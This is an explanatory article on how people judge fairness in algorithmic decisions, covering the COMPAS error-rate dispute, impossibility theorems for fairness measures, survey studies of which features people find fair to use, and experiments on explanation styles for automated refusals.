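# What people judge to be fair in algorithmic decisions, and whether their judgements can be built into algorithms

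## Fairness in algorithmic decisions and the idea of asking people

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer models to make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a promotion, what an insurance policy costs, or whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A model learns patterns from records of earlier cases, such as past borrowers or defendants, and produces a prediction about each new one. Research on algorithmic fairness examines when such decisions treat people unfairly and how to prevent it. Most of this research starts from a definition of fairness that the researchers supply. Since about 2017, some researchers have instead asked the public what is fair, using surveys, experiments and interviews, and some of them want to build the answers into the algorithms. They collect fairness judgements, which are people's stated views that a decision,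 an input or a procedure is fair or unfair. A system's perceived fairness is how fair people say it is, whether or not it meets any legal, moral or mathematical standard.

### COMPAS and the dispute over its errors

The standard example in this field is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that the company Northpointe sold to US courts and probation services. Most defendants answer a long questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Some questions are about the current charge and past offences. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reproduces others, which are about school grades, trouble paying bills and friends who have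 been arrested. In Broward County, Florida, judges see the score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

The dispute began in 2016, when the US newsroom ProPublica published its investigation *Machine Bias* and a technical companion, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so all the figures below measure arrests, which are only a proxy for crime. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received that prediction. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

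Northpointe and several academics replied that this was the wrong comparison. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so the score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data processing error had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the share of predictions that come true but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's central finding therefore survives the correction, which doesn't settle the argument over what the finding means.

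### Why no tool can satisfy every measure

Each side relied on a group fairness measure, a formula that compares some statistic between social groups. In the versions below, a positive prediction is one that the person will reoffend, and the percentages are calculated from ProPublica's uncorrected counts.

- Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive a positive prediction. COMPAS gave one to 59% of black and 35% of white defendants.
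- Equal accuracy requires that the same share of predictions prove right. The shares were 64% and 67%.
- Equal false positive rates require that, among people who do not reoffend, the same share of each group receive a positive prediction (45% and 23%).
- Equal false negative rates require that, among people who do reoffend, the same share of each group escape one (28% and 48%).
- Calibration requires that any given score correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. A simpler relative, predictive parity, applies this only to everyone above the cut-off (63% and 59%).

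The obstacle to building a tool that meets all five is the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend, and that the tool can attach only two labels, high-risk and low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B, with a label as reliable as A's | Group B, with error rates equal to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
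| Get the high-risk label | 40 | 16 | 28 |
| Of these, reoffend | 30 (75%) | 12 (75%) | 12 (43%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Accuracy | 70% | 88% | 76% |

In the middle column, the high-risk label is right three times in four, as in group A, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B. In the right-hand column, labelling twelve more people in group B who will not reoffend removes that difference. The label then means a 75% risk in group A and a 43% risk in group B, so a judge who knows this has a reason to read it differently depending on the defendant's group. Demographic parity would require labelling 40 people in group B, where only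 20 will reoffend, so at least half of those labels would be wrong.

The numbers are no accident of the example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation behind them. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

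If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups and p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the high-risk label is never wrong. In the table, p / (1 − p) is 1 for group A and ¼ for group B, so group A's FPR is four times group B's. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. So at any cut-off where COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, at least one of its error rates must differ between the two groups. The disparity persists at a cut-off of 7, although some critics had blamed it on ProPublica's low cut-off.

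Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express probabilities. They combined calibration with two conditions that generalise equal error rates: reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. A tool that comes close to meeting all three must also come close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a person or a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

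Adding more definitions has not resolved the conflict. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list twenty measures, including versions of individual fairness, which requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. They note that the measures are often incompatible, and that most cover only a single attribute with two values, such as race divided into two groups. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Mathematics can establish how much satisfying one measure sacrifices the others, but someone still has to decide which sacrifice to accept.

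### Letting people's judgements guide the choice

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, proposed using experiments on people's judgements to choose a measure of fairness. They reasoned that the right measure depends on the setting, so a tool for bail and a tool for cancer diagnosis may need different ones. Because the predictions affect people's lives, they argued, the most appropriate measure in a given setting is the one that reflects what people there regard as fair.

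This approach is descriptive. Descriptive claims are about what people think is fair, and normative claims are about what is fair or what someone ought to do. A larger or more representative survey can overturn the claim that most people favour equal false positive rates, but overturning the claim that courts ought to equalise them requires moral and legal argument. Srivastava and colleagues move from descriptive to normative claims by adding the premise that a measure of fairness should match the public's sense of justice. A later section discusses whether that premise holds.

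Grgić-Hlača and colleagues were more cautious. They presented descriptive research as a complement to normative work, which they thought had tended to assume that society already agrees on what fair decision-making is. They also focused on an algorithm's inputs rather than its outputs, asking whether it is fair to use a given feature in a given decision. A feature is one piece of information about a person that an algorithm uses, such as the number of prior offences. Lay people can judge whether a feature is fair to use without learning what a false positive rate is, and their answers can have nothing to do with differences between groups.

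Economists had taken a similar step decades earlier. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested formal rules for dividing goods, including the utilitarian rule that maximises total benefit, against the answers of experimental subjects. They proposed calling a rule untenable if what it prescribed differed significantly from "observed ethical judgements". In a similar survey, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, respondents had to divide 12 grapefruit justly between Jones and Smith, who differed in their needs, their tastes or their beliefs about the fruit. Konow (2003), in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, later assessed a wide range of theories of justice by how accurately they describe the preferences of people with nothing at stake. Yaari and Bar-Hillel adopted the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which one revises principles and judgements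 in the light of each other. They accepted that at some point one may keep a good theory and reject the judgements that contradict it, but thought the study of justice was still far from that point.

### Four dimensions of justice

The group measures above all compare outcomes or errors, but people can object to a decision on other grounds. To cover these, researchers have turned to organisational psychology, which studies, among other things, how employees react to decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) adopted four dimensions of justice from that field in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, and whether people get what they deserve. Procedural justice concerns the process and logic behind a decision. Informational justice concerns whether the explanation is candid, thorough and suited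 to the person who receives it. Interactional justice concerns whether the decision-maker treats the person with dignity and respect.

A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail because of a risk score could make four kinds of complaint. A distributive complaint is that another person with the same record went home. A procedural one is that the score was based partly on friends' arrests. An informational one is that nobody will explain how the score was calculated, and an interactional one is that the hearing consisted of an official reading out a number.

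The dimensions are distinct but correlated. Studies of human decision-makers have found that a thorough explanation helps people assess the procedure, and that people who think the procedure is just are more likely to think the outcome is just, even when it goes against them. Binns and colleagues point out that legal rights to an explanation rest on similar reasoning, and they tested whether it holds for algorithms.

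Researchers use these terms differently. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies and found that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of features. Social scientists usually also include other qualities, such as whether a procedure is consistent and whether anyone can revoke its decisions. Two studies of procedural fairness may therefore have measured different things.

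### How researchers collect fairness judgements

The most common instrument is a vignette, a short description of a decision, followed by a rating scale. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told respondents that judges in Broward County had started to use a computer program for bail decisions and that the program took a certain feature into account. They also gave a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire. Respondents then rated their agreement that it is fair to use this information to decide on bail, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"). These ratings are easy to compare across features and people, but they do not force a trade-off. A respondent can reject every feature without considering how the program would then predict anything. A rating of 4 is also hard to interpret, since the respondent may have a balanced view or no view.

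Wording and order can distort such answers. The researchers asked five people to think aloud while completing a draft, and revised the questions until no new problems came up. They also shuffled the order of features. They ran a separate pilot survey without fairness questions to see whether mentioning fairness changed how people described the features, and found that it made very little difference.

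A pairwise choice forces a trade-off. Srivastava and colleagues showed each participant ten imaginary people, with their race, gender and true outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms that made the same number of mistakes. The participant had to pick the more discriminatory algorithm. There were 9,262 possible comparisons, so a program chose each new one based on the participant's earlier answers. In simulations, this procedure identified the measure behind a person's choices after about 20 comparisons, whereas a random sequence needed at least 600. This kind of elicitation lets researchers infer a standard that participants never have to state. However, it can only select among the measures the researchers include, of which there were four in the main experiment, so it would not reveal that someone was using a different one. Participants were also asked which algorithm was more discriminatory,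 which is a narrower question than which was more unfair.

Interviews and open questions bring out reasons that no researcher had thought to list, but the samples are usually too small to show how common a reason is. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 22 were quantitative, seven were purely qualitative and ten mixed the two. Seven of the 39 measured fairness with a single question, and 16 adapted scales that psychologists had built for human decisions. No one had validated a scale for algorithmic decisions that covers the several dimensions of fairness.

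How researchers ask about fairness can change the result even when the facts stay the same. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had participants play pirates who receive a share of buried treasure. Participants appeared more satisfied when the researchers asked whether their share was acceptable than when the researchers offered them a swap with another pirate and treated a refusal as a sign of fairness. However, the offer also appeals to self-interest, and the researchers found that selfishness was the main motive for swapping. The different results therefore don't necessarily mean that people are confused about fairness.

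Many studies recruit crowdworkers, people who complete small online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowdworkers are quick to reach and tend to answer carefully, but they are not representative of the population. Of the 196 US crowdworkers whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed, 57% called themselves liberal and 51% had a degree, against about 33% and 30% of the US public. The team therefore also surveyed a panel of 380 people whom a survey firm had selected to match the census, of whom 37% called themselves liberal and 32% had a degree. The two samples ranked the features in a similar order, though members of the panel agreed less with one another. A matched panel still represents only its own country, and 23 of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed took place in the United States alone.

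Matching a sample to the census also does not ensure that respondents have experienced the decision themselves. Nearly all of these instruments describe a hypothetical case to people whose liberty or income does not depend on it. Binns and colleagues accepted that their invented cases were less realistic than surveys of people who had been through such decisions, but inventing cases let them test styles of explanation that hardly any deployed system yet offered. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues left for future work the question of whether answers like those they collected match what people think when they face a real algorithm.

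## How people judge the information an algorithm uses

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the COMPAS questionnaire people consider fair to use in a bail decision, and why they accept some and reject others. In September and October 2017, their crowdworkers and the members of their census-matched panel each rated ten features from the questionnaire. The table gives the crowdworkers' answers, where 1 to 3 counts as unfair, 4 as neutral and 5 to 7 as fair. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

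| Feature | Fair | Neutral | Unfair | Mean rating | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 3% | 6.38 | 0.78 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 3% | 6.37 | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 7% | 24% | 4.84 | 0.28 |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 9% | 29% | 4.49 | 0.20 |
| Personality | 46% | 10% | 44% | 3.87 | 0.14 |
| Criminal attitudes | 40% | 9% | 51% | 3.63 | 0.15 |
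| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 7% | 64% | 3.14 | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 7% | 67% | 2.78 | 0.27 |
| Quality of social life and free time | 23% | 7% | 70% | 2.70 | 0.29 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 8% | 71% | 2.70 | 0.29 |

Almost all the crowdworkers accepted the use of the current charge and the defendant's own record, while only about one in five accepted the use of education. More than half rejected five of the ten features. US anti-discrimination law does not restrict the use of any of those five, as it does with race or sex, so people object to much that the law permits.

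Each feature came with a single sample question, which may have affected people's answers. For personality, the question was whether the defendant can "sweet talk" people, and for criminal attitudes it was whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Someone who thought the question was silly may have rated the whole feature lower.

### Measuring agreement

The last column of the table measures consensus, using entropy, which is higher the more evenly answers spread over the available options. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of unfair, neutral and fair ratings, then:

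H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

consensus = 1 − H / log₂ 3

Dividing H by log₂ 3, its largest possible value with three options, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if a third of people choose each option. For personality, the shares are 0.44, 0.10 and 0.46. The three terms are about 0.52, 0.33 and 0.52, so H is 1.37. Dividing this by log₂ 3, or 1.58, gives 0.86, and subtracting that from 1 gives a consensus of 0.14.

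The score is easy to misread. Education scores only 0.29, although 71% of the crowdworkers agreed that using it is unfair, while a population split evenly between fair and unfair, with nobody neutral, would score 0.37. This is because entropy depends on how many categories the answers fall into and how evenly they are spread, not on whether those categories are adjacent or opposite. The percentage of people who gave each answer is more useful for finding out whether a majority supports using a feature.

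### Eight possible reasons

To explain the ratings, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that people might consider when they judge a feature. They drew these properties from law, philosophy and the social sciences.

- Reliability is whether anyone can assess the information reliably, as courts require of evidence.
- Relevance is whether the information bears on the decision, which courts also require.
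- Privacy is whether the information is private. The model here is the rule that courts exclude evidence from illegal searches.
- Volitionality is whether a person can change the feature by making a choice. Luck egalitarians, a school of political philosophers, hold that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they did not choose, such as a parent's arrest.
- "Causes outcome" is whether the feature can cause a defendant to breach bail.
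- "Causes vicious cycle" is whether using the feature can trap people in worsening circumstances. If courts treat people more harshly because their friends have records, more people end up with records, and so more people have friends with records.
- "Causes disparity in outcomes" is whether using the feature can harm groups that the law protects, such as racial or religious groups.
- "Caused by group membership" is whether belonging to such a group can bring the feature about.

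In a first pilot survey, people rated the fairness of each feature and then ticked their reasons from this list. They chose relevance in 74% of responses, and reliability and "causes outcome" in more than 40% each. They chose every listed reason in at least 15% of responses, and "Other" in fewer than 3%. The researchers concluded that the list is largely complete. The low figure for "Other" is weak evidence of that, because ticking a listed reason is easier than writing one.

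The main survey didn't ask for reasons. People rated each feature for fairness and also rated their agreement with eight statements about it, such as "Information about [the feature] can be assessed reliably". The researchers then tested whether a person's eight property ratings predict the same person's fairness rating. They used logistic regression, which gives each property a weight and adds up the weighted ratings to estimate the probability p that the person calls the feature fair:

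log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Here x₁ to x₈ are the property ratings and b₁ to b₈ are the weights, which are the same for everyone. The researchers fitted the model on half of the data and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. It correctly predicted 88% of the crowdworkers' judgements and 87% of the panel's. Neutral ratings counted as fair, so always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57% of the crowdworkers' judgements.

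To compare the properties, the researchers fitted the model to both samples together and calculated an odds ratio for each property. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds of a person calling a feature fair when one property's rating rises by one point and the other seven stay the same. For relevance, it is 2.47. If a person has a 50% chance of calling a feature fair, the odds are 1. One more point of relevance raises the odds to 2.47, a probability of 2.47 / 3.47, or about 71%. The last column of the next table repeats this calculation for every property.

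| Property | Odds ratio | A 50% chance of "fair" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.47 | 71% |
| Causes outcome | 1.29 | 56% |
| Reliability | 1.27 | 56% |
| Volitionality | 1.18 | 54% |
| Caused by group membership | 1.03 (not significant) | 51% |
| Privacy | 0.95 | 49% |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | 0.95 (not significant) | 49% |
| Causes vicious cycle | 0.84 | 46% |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not expect these exact ratios to hold in other settings.

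### Where discrimination went

The two properties that concern discrimination had no statistically significant effect, which is surprising in a field that began with a dispute about race. Part of the explanation is statistical. Privacy and "causes disparity in outcomes" have the same estimated odds ratio, 0.95, but the effect of privacy is just significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.049) and that of disparity is not (p = 0.159), so these results are no reason to think that people care about one and not the other. The model also holds relevance constant, so if some people call neighbourhood safety irrelevant because they think it stands in for race, their objection shows up as an effect of relevance.

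The results also depend on which features people are asked about, and the ten did not include race, sex or age. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 people in the United States which features a tool that predicts reoffending should use. Criminal history was supported by 91.5%, close to the 94% in the 2018 survey, while 35.5% supported using age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race.

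The participants had just judged pairs of real defendants from Maryland who had similar records but received opposite predictions, and some explained their verdicts in writing. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, participants called the difference in predictions unfair and gave race no weight. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, they used it to defend the difference, mostly because a younger person is less mature and has more years left in which to offend. People seem to accept age as useful information but reject the use of race. Nobody chooses their age, so accepting it fits the small weight of volitionality in the 2018 model.

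Discrimination also comes up when people discuss credit. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants talked through the features of a credit decision, which included age, gender and being a foreign worker. Sixteen participants objected that some feature was not relevant, and 12 objected to judging people by inherent traits. The 2018 result therefore tells us little about how much people care about discrimination in general, because it covers only features that the law already allows.

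### Disagreement about facts or about morals

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded from their model that people disagree about which features are fair mainly because they disagree about the properties of those features, and that they reason from properties to fairness in much the same way. Researchers might one day use data to establish whether a feature causes people to breach bail, and could use surveys to learn the shared reasoning. One formula could then serve almost everybody, which would make fairness judgements easier to encode. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, repeats the conclusion.

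Several findings support this. Consensus on the causal properties, among which the researchers included volitionality, was below 0.5 for every feature, and consensus on the two discrimination properties was below 0.2. Consensus on relevance, reliability and privacy was above 0.5 for some features, and people tended to agree on whether those features were fair to use. For more than 85% of the crowdworkers, a single set of weights also predicted at least 80% of their judgements.

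As a more direct check, the researchers then fitted the model on some of the crowdworkers' answers, used it to predict the rest, and calculated the consensus among the predictions for each feature. This closely tracked the consensus among the crowdworkers' actual answers. The model applies the same weights to everyone, so any disagreement among its predictions must come from differences in the property ratings. The researchers inferred that these differences account for a significant part of the disagreement about fairness.

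All of this assumes that people assess the properties first and then judge fairness. But each person gave both sets of ratings in the same survey. Someone who dislikes the use of friends' arrests may rate the information as irrelevant and unreliable because of that dislike. The model would still predict this person's fairness rating very well, even though the dislike came before the assessment of the properties.

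To address this, the researchers compared the main survey with their pilot survey, which had no fairness questions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was below 0.1 for 90% of the questions and below 0.14 for the others. So about as many people gave each property rating in both surveys, but the comparison cannot show which people gave it. If half of the respondents in each survey called a feature relevant, the divergence would be zero even if they were exactly the half who consider it fair in the main survey and could be any half in the pilot. Respondents can also form a view about fairness before they reach any question, as soon as they read that judges use a computer program for bail. The check on predicted consensus has the same weakness, since the property ratings it uses may already reflect a view about fairness.

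Respondents may also have understood "relevant" in a moral sense. They rated whether information "is relevant for making this decision" and whether it is fair to decide on bail using it. In everyday speech, calling information irrelevant can mean that it should not count. If respondents used the word that way, the model predicts fairness partly from a second measurement of fairness. Two people could then call friends' arrests irrelevant for different moral reasons, one because nobody should suffer for what others do and the other because the police arrest some groups more than others, and the model would represent their reasoning as the same.

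The model is also least accurate when people are least sure. It misclassified 1% of ratings of 7 and 6% of ratings of 1, but 33% of neutral ratings and 36% of ratings of 3. Neutral ratings and ratings of 3 make up 17% of the crowdworkers' answers but about half of the errors. The researchers suggested that people may have no clear reasoning when they give a neutral rating. That is plausible, but it means that the shared formula works best for judgements that people hold firmly and is little help with the rest.

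Finally, it is doubtful that the properties are matters of fact. One can establish from records how often defendants from unsafe neighbourhoods miss a court date, but whether the neighbourhood *causes* them to do so depends partly on what one compares it with. Whether people could have chosen to live elsewhere is as much a political question as an empirical one, and "vicious cycle" is already a moral description. The researchers called these assessments only "seemingly" more objective than moral reasoning. Even complete agreement about causes might not bring agreement about fairness. In the model, one point of relevance counts as much as three to four points of "causes outcome", so much of the disagreement would remain unless people's views of relevance also changed.

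The study shows that people who describe a feature in the same way on these eight scales mostly agree on whether it is fair. A single survey cannot show whether their descriptions cause those judgements.

### From bail to five other decisions

Albach's master's thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), repeated the bail survey and extended it to child protection, hospital care, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. Albach and Wright (2021) published a conference paper under the same title. In total, 2,157 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each took part in one of several surveys between November 2019 and June 2020. In the first survey, 485 people each considered one kind of decision and rated eight to ten features for fairness and for the eight properties. Many of the features came from real tools, such as the program that helps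 staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

People again showed little agreement. Only ten of the 56 features in the six surveys had a consensus score above 0.5, and five of those were in the loan survey, where features such as income bear directly on the decision. Thirty scored below 0.3. The more people agreed about a feature's properties, the more they tended to agree about its fairness, with a correlation of 0.72.

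The property ratings again predicted fairness judgements well. With neutral ratings left out, the model predicted these judgements correctly 77.7% of the time for unemployment aid, 87.6% for loans and 82.6% for bail. The comparable figure for the 2018 crowdworkers was 90.5%. Albach ran the new analysis on the old data and got 90.9%, so the gap comes from the answers, not the method. A model trained on one kind of decision was also right about the others 79% to 82% of the time on average. This is the best evidence that the link between properties and fairness is not limited to bail. The doubts about what the link means remain, because each person again supplied both sets of ratings.

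Albach found that in most cases relevance alone predicted fairness judgements as well as all eight properties together. Many of the other properties, taken singly, were barely better predictors than always guessing the more common answer. The same was true of the 2018 data, although the 2018 paper had not reported it. The moral reasoning that people seemed to share may therefore be a single step from "relevant" to "fair", rather than a weighing of eight considerations.

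Two further surveys tested what people mean by "relevant". In one, 585 people rated a more precise property instead, whether using the information would make the decisions more accurate. If "relevant" had just meant "fair", this property should have predicted judgements of fairness much less well. Predictions did get worse for every kind of decision except hospital care, which suggests that some people had treated the two words as synonyms. But in most cases accuracy alone still predicted better than any combination of the remaining seven properties. In the other survey, 592 people rated only those seven. Reliability and "causes outcome" gained weight, but the predictions hardly improved, so relevance had not masked another strong predictor.

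Albach concluded that people mainly consider whether a feature makes the decision more accurate, but there were exceptions. Among respondents who were not white, whether they thought a feature causes the outcome was a better predictor of their judgements about hospital care than whether they thought it improves accuracy. Among women, accuracy was a much weaker predictor of judgements about insurance. When demographic groups disagreed about whether a feature was fair, they mostly did not disagree in the same way about its properties, which suggests that such disagreements are not only about facts.

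Albach's results suggest that people may consider an algorithm less fair if removing features makes it less accurate. This would complicate the view, common among computer scientists, that fairness and accuracy conflict because removing objectionable features leaves an algorithm with less information. However, respondents only guessed which features improve accuracy, and nobody told them whether they were right. A person may assume that credit history predicts well because they think it is fair to use.

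### Accuracy that people can and cannot understand

An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what people know about accuracy. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, built one around a small job, labelling photographs of dogs by breed. In a pilot, 50 people in the United States rated 13 features for relevance, volitionality and fairness in hiring for this kind of work. On a five-point scale, features rated one point more relevant were rated about 0.9 points fairer on average, and volitionality made no difference.

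In the main experiment, the researchers described three hiring algorithms. The first used only a worker's performance on a labelling test. The second added eyesight and age, which people in the pilot had judged relevant but outside a person's control. The third added the occupation and income of the worker's parents, which people had judged neither relevant nor controllable, but which supposedly made the algorithm even more accurate. In one version the stated accuracies were 73.0%, 81.9% and 94.7%, and in another the gaps were smaller. None of the algorithms existed, and the researchers hired at random and explained the deception afterwards.

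Two groups of people judged these algorithms. The 114 "selectors" each saw two of the algorithms and their accuracies, and recommended one for use. As Albach's account predicts, they strongly preferred the more accurate algorithm and mostly called it the fairer one too, even when it used parents' income.

The 1,404 "workers" believed that one of the algorithms had decided whether to hire them. Those who got the job did not care which one it was. Those who were rejected and had seen the algorithms' accuracies were more positive about the two that used features outside their control. The difference was significant in their judgements of whether the decision was justified and in their satisfaction, but not in their judgements of whether the procedure was fair.

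At the end, each worker received a dollar and could give part of it to the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among workers who had not seen the accuracies, those who were not hired were less likely to share if the algorithm had used their parents' occupation and income. Knowing that these features improved accuracy weakened this effect but did not quite remove it. Estornell and colleagues concluded that people choosing an algorithm take accuracy as proof of relevance, while people subject to it also want a connection they can understand. The stakes were tiny, as a hired worker earned only 50 cents more. The researchers also warned against concluding that people do not care about volitionality. Workers with poor eyesight, for instance, were about a point less positive on a five-point scale than the others.

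Little of this evidence comes from outside the United States. Starke and colleagues found two studies of perceived fairness from the United Kingdom, two from the Netherlands, one each from Germany, South Korea and China, and four that covered several countries. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected people's reasoning to depend on their society's norms and suggested repeating the eight-property survey in other countries, but nobody seems to have published such a repeat.

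Information can make predictions more accurate even when people don't understand its connection to the outcome. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) reports that some insurers in the Netherlands charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. Presumably they had found that people at such addresses had more accidents. A house number is not a protected characteristic under discrimination law, and if the correlation is real, using it makes the predictions more accurate. But customers can't see what the letter has to do with how they drive, and such pricing is very unpopular with the Dutch public, according to Radboud University.

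## How people judge an automated decision and its explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that use certain automated systems to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they can do in many ways. Binns and colleagues tested whether the type of explanation changes how just a decision seems. Participants read about a particular person, the information the computer had, and the decision that followed, whereas the bail surveys had asked about one feature at a time without giving an outcome.

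### Four ways to explain a refusal

The cases came from five settings: a personal loan, a promotion at work, car insurance priced with a sensor in the car, an overbooked flight from which the airline moves some passengers, and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Every decision went against the person, because that is when people are most likely to ask for an explanation. The results don't cover decisions in a person's favour.

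One case is about Sarah, who is 35 and has driven for 17 years. She drives 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, breaks the speed limit about once every two months, and has had one accident, which was not her fault. The computer did not offer her the cheapest premium. Participants read such a decision with no explanation or with one of four styles:

- Input influence lists each piece of information with a score for how strongly it counted for or against the person. One loan applicant's existing debts counted as minus 7.
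- Sensitivity gives the changes that would have reversed the decision. One loan applicant would have succeeded with an extra £2,000 of income.
- Case-based explanations describe a similar person from the past. Sarah's insurer mentioned Claire, a 38-year-old customer who drove about as much as Sarah, sometimes broke the speed limit, and had an accident in the following year.
- Demographic explanations give statistics about people in the same categories. One customer with a frozen account learned that the same had happened to 1.5% of women.

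Participants then rated five statements on a five-point scale: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair, and that the person deserved the outcome. The researchers included the statement about agreement because people in early tests had treated the others as roundabout ways of asking whether they agreed. They dropped questions about interactional justice, such as whether the person had been able to express their views, because people found them hard to apply to a computer. So the study has no score for disrespectful treatment, although participants raised it straight away when they could talk freely.

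### What people object to

Nineteen people from a small British city each worked through 15 cases while thinking aloud. Many first reacted to the lack of human contact, calling the decisions impersonal and complaining that nobody could negotiate. One participant called the system "rude" and its exact cut-offs "mean".

Many also objected to statistical generalisation. One said a demographic explanation was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Others only wanted to know how many previous customers the company had looked at. More data would satisfy them, but not someone who rejects judging an individual by other people's behaviour. Some participants were more comfortable with predictions from a person's own past, and one accepted that an applicant who already had debts was refused a loan.

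Participants also asked what the person could have done differently. They liked sensitivity explanations that offered a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less, and thought an outcome undeserved if it depended on gender or place of birth. Demographic explanations gave them nothing to act on. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues called a person's control over a factor volitionality, and it had only a small weight in their model of bail judgements. It may matter more here because people who are told why they were refused want to know what to do next. But one participant worried that people who know how an algorithm works will learn to game it.

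Participants also complained that relevant circumstances were left out. They wanted the bank to look at an applicant's credit score or ask more questions. One pointed out that the past borrower in a case-based explanation might have stopped paying because of a terminal illness.

Finally, some participants doubted that "fair" applies to a machine. One said that you can't really judge a computer "if you tell it to do something and it just does it". Another said a decision was not fair but was understandable from the company's point of view. A third said the applicant deserved the outcome given how the model worked, but that whether he *actually* deserved it remained to be seen, so this participant could honestly have chosen either end of the rating scale.

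### When the style of explanation matters

Two online experiments in the UK measured these reactions. The larger one divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. Binns and colleagues left out the flight decisions because almost everyone in the interviews had thought them so unfair that an explanation could hardly make a difference.

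The researchers first checked whether the dimensions of justice are correlated as they are for human decisions. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations, which are 0 if two ratings are unrelated and 1 if they put the answers in exactly the same order.

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fair process and deserved outcome | 0.69 |
| Fair process and appropriate factors | 0.60 |
| Appropriate factors and deserved outcome | 0.51 |
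| Fair process and understanding | 0.40 |
| Appropriate factors and understanding | 0.40 |
| Understanding and deserved outcome | 0.36 |

All the correlations are positive, as assumed in the legal case for explanations, but the correlations with understanding are the weakest. Judgements of fairness were more closely related to whether people approved of the factors than to whether they understood the process. As in the bail surveys, the correlations can't show which judgement came first.

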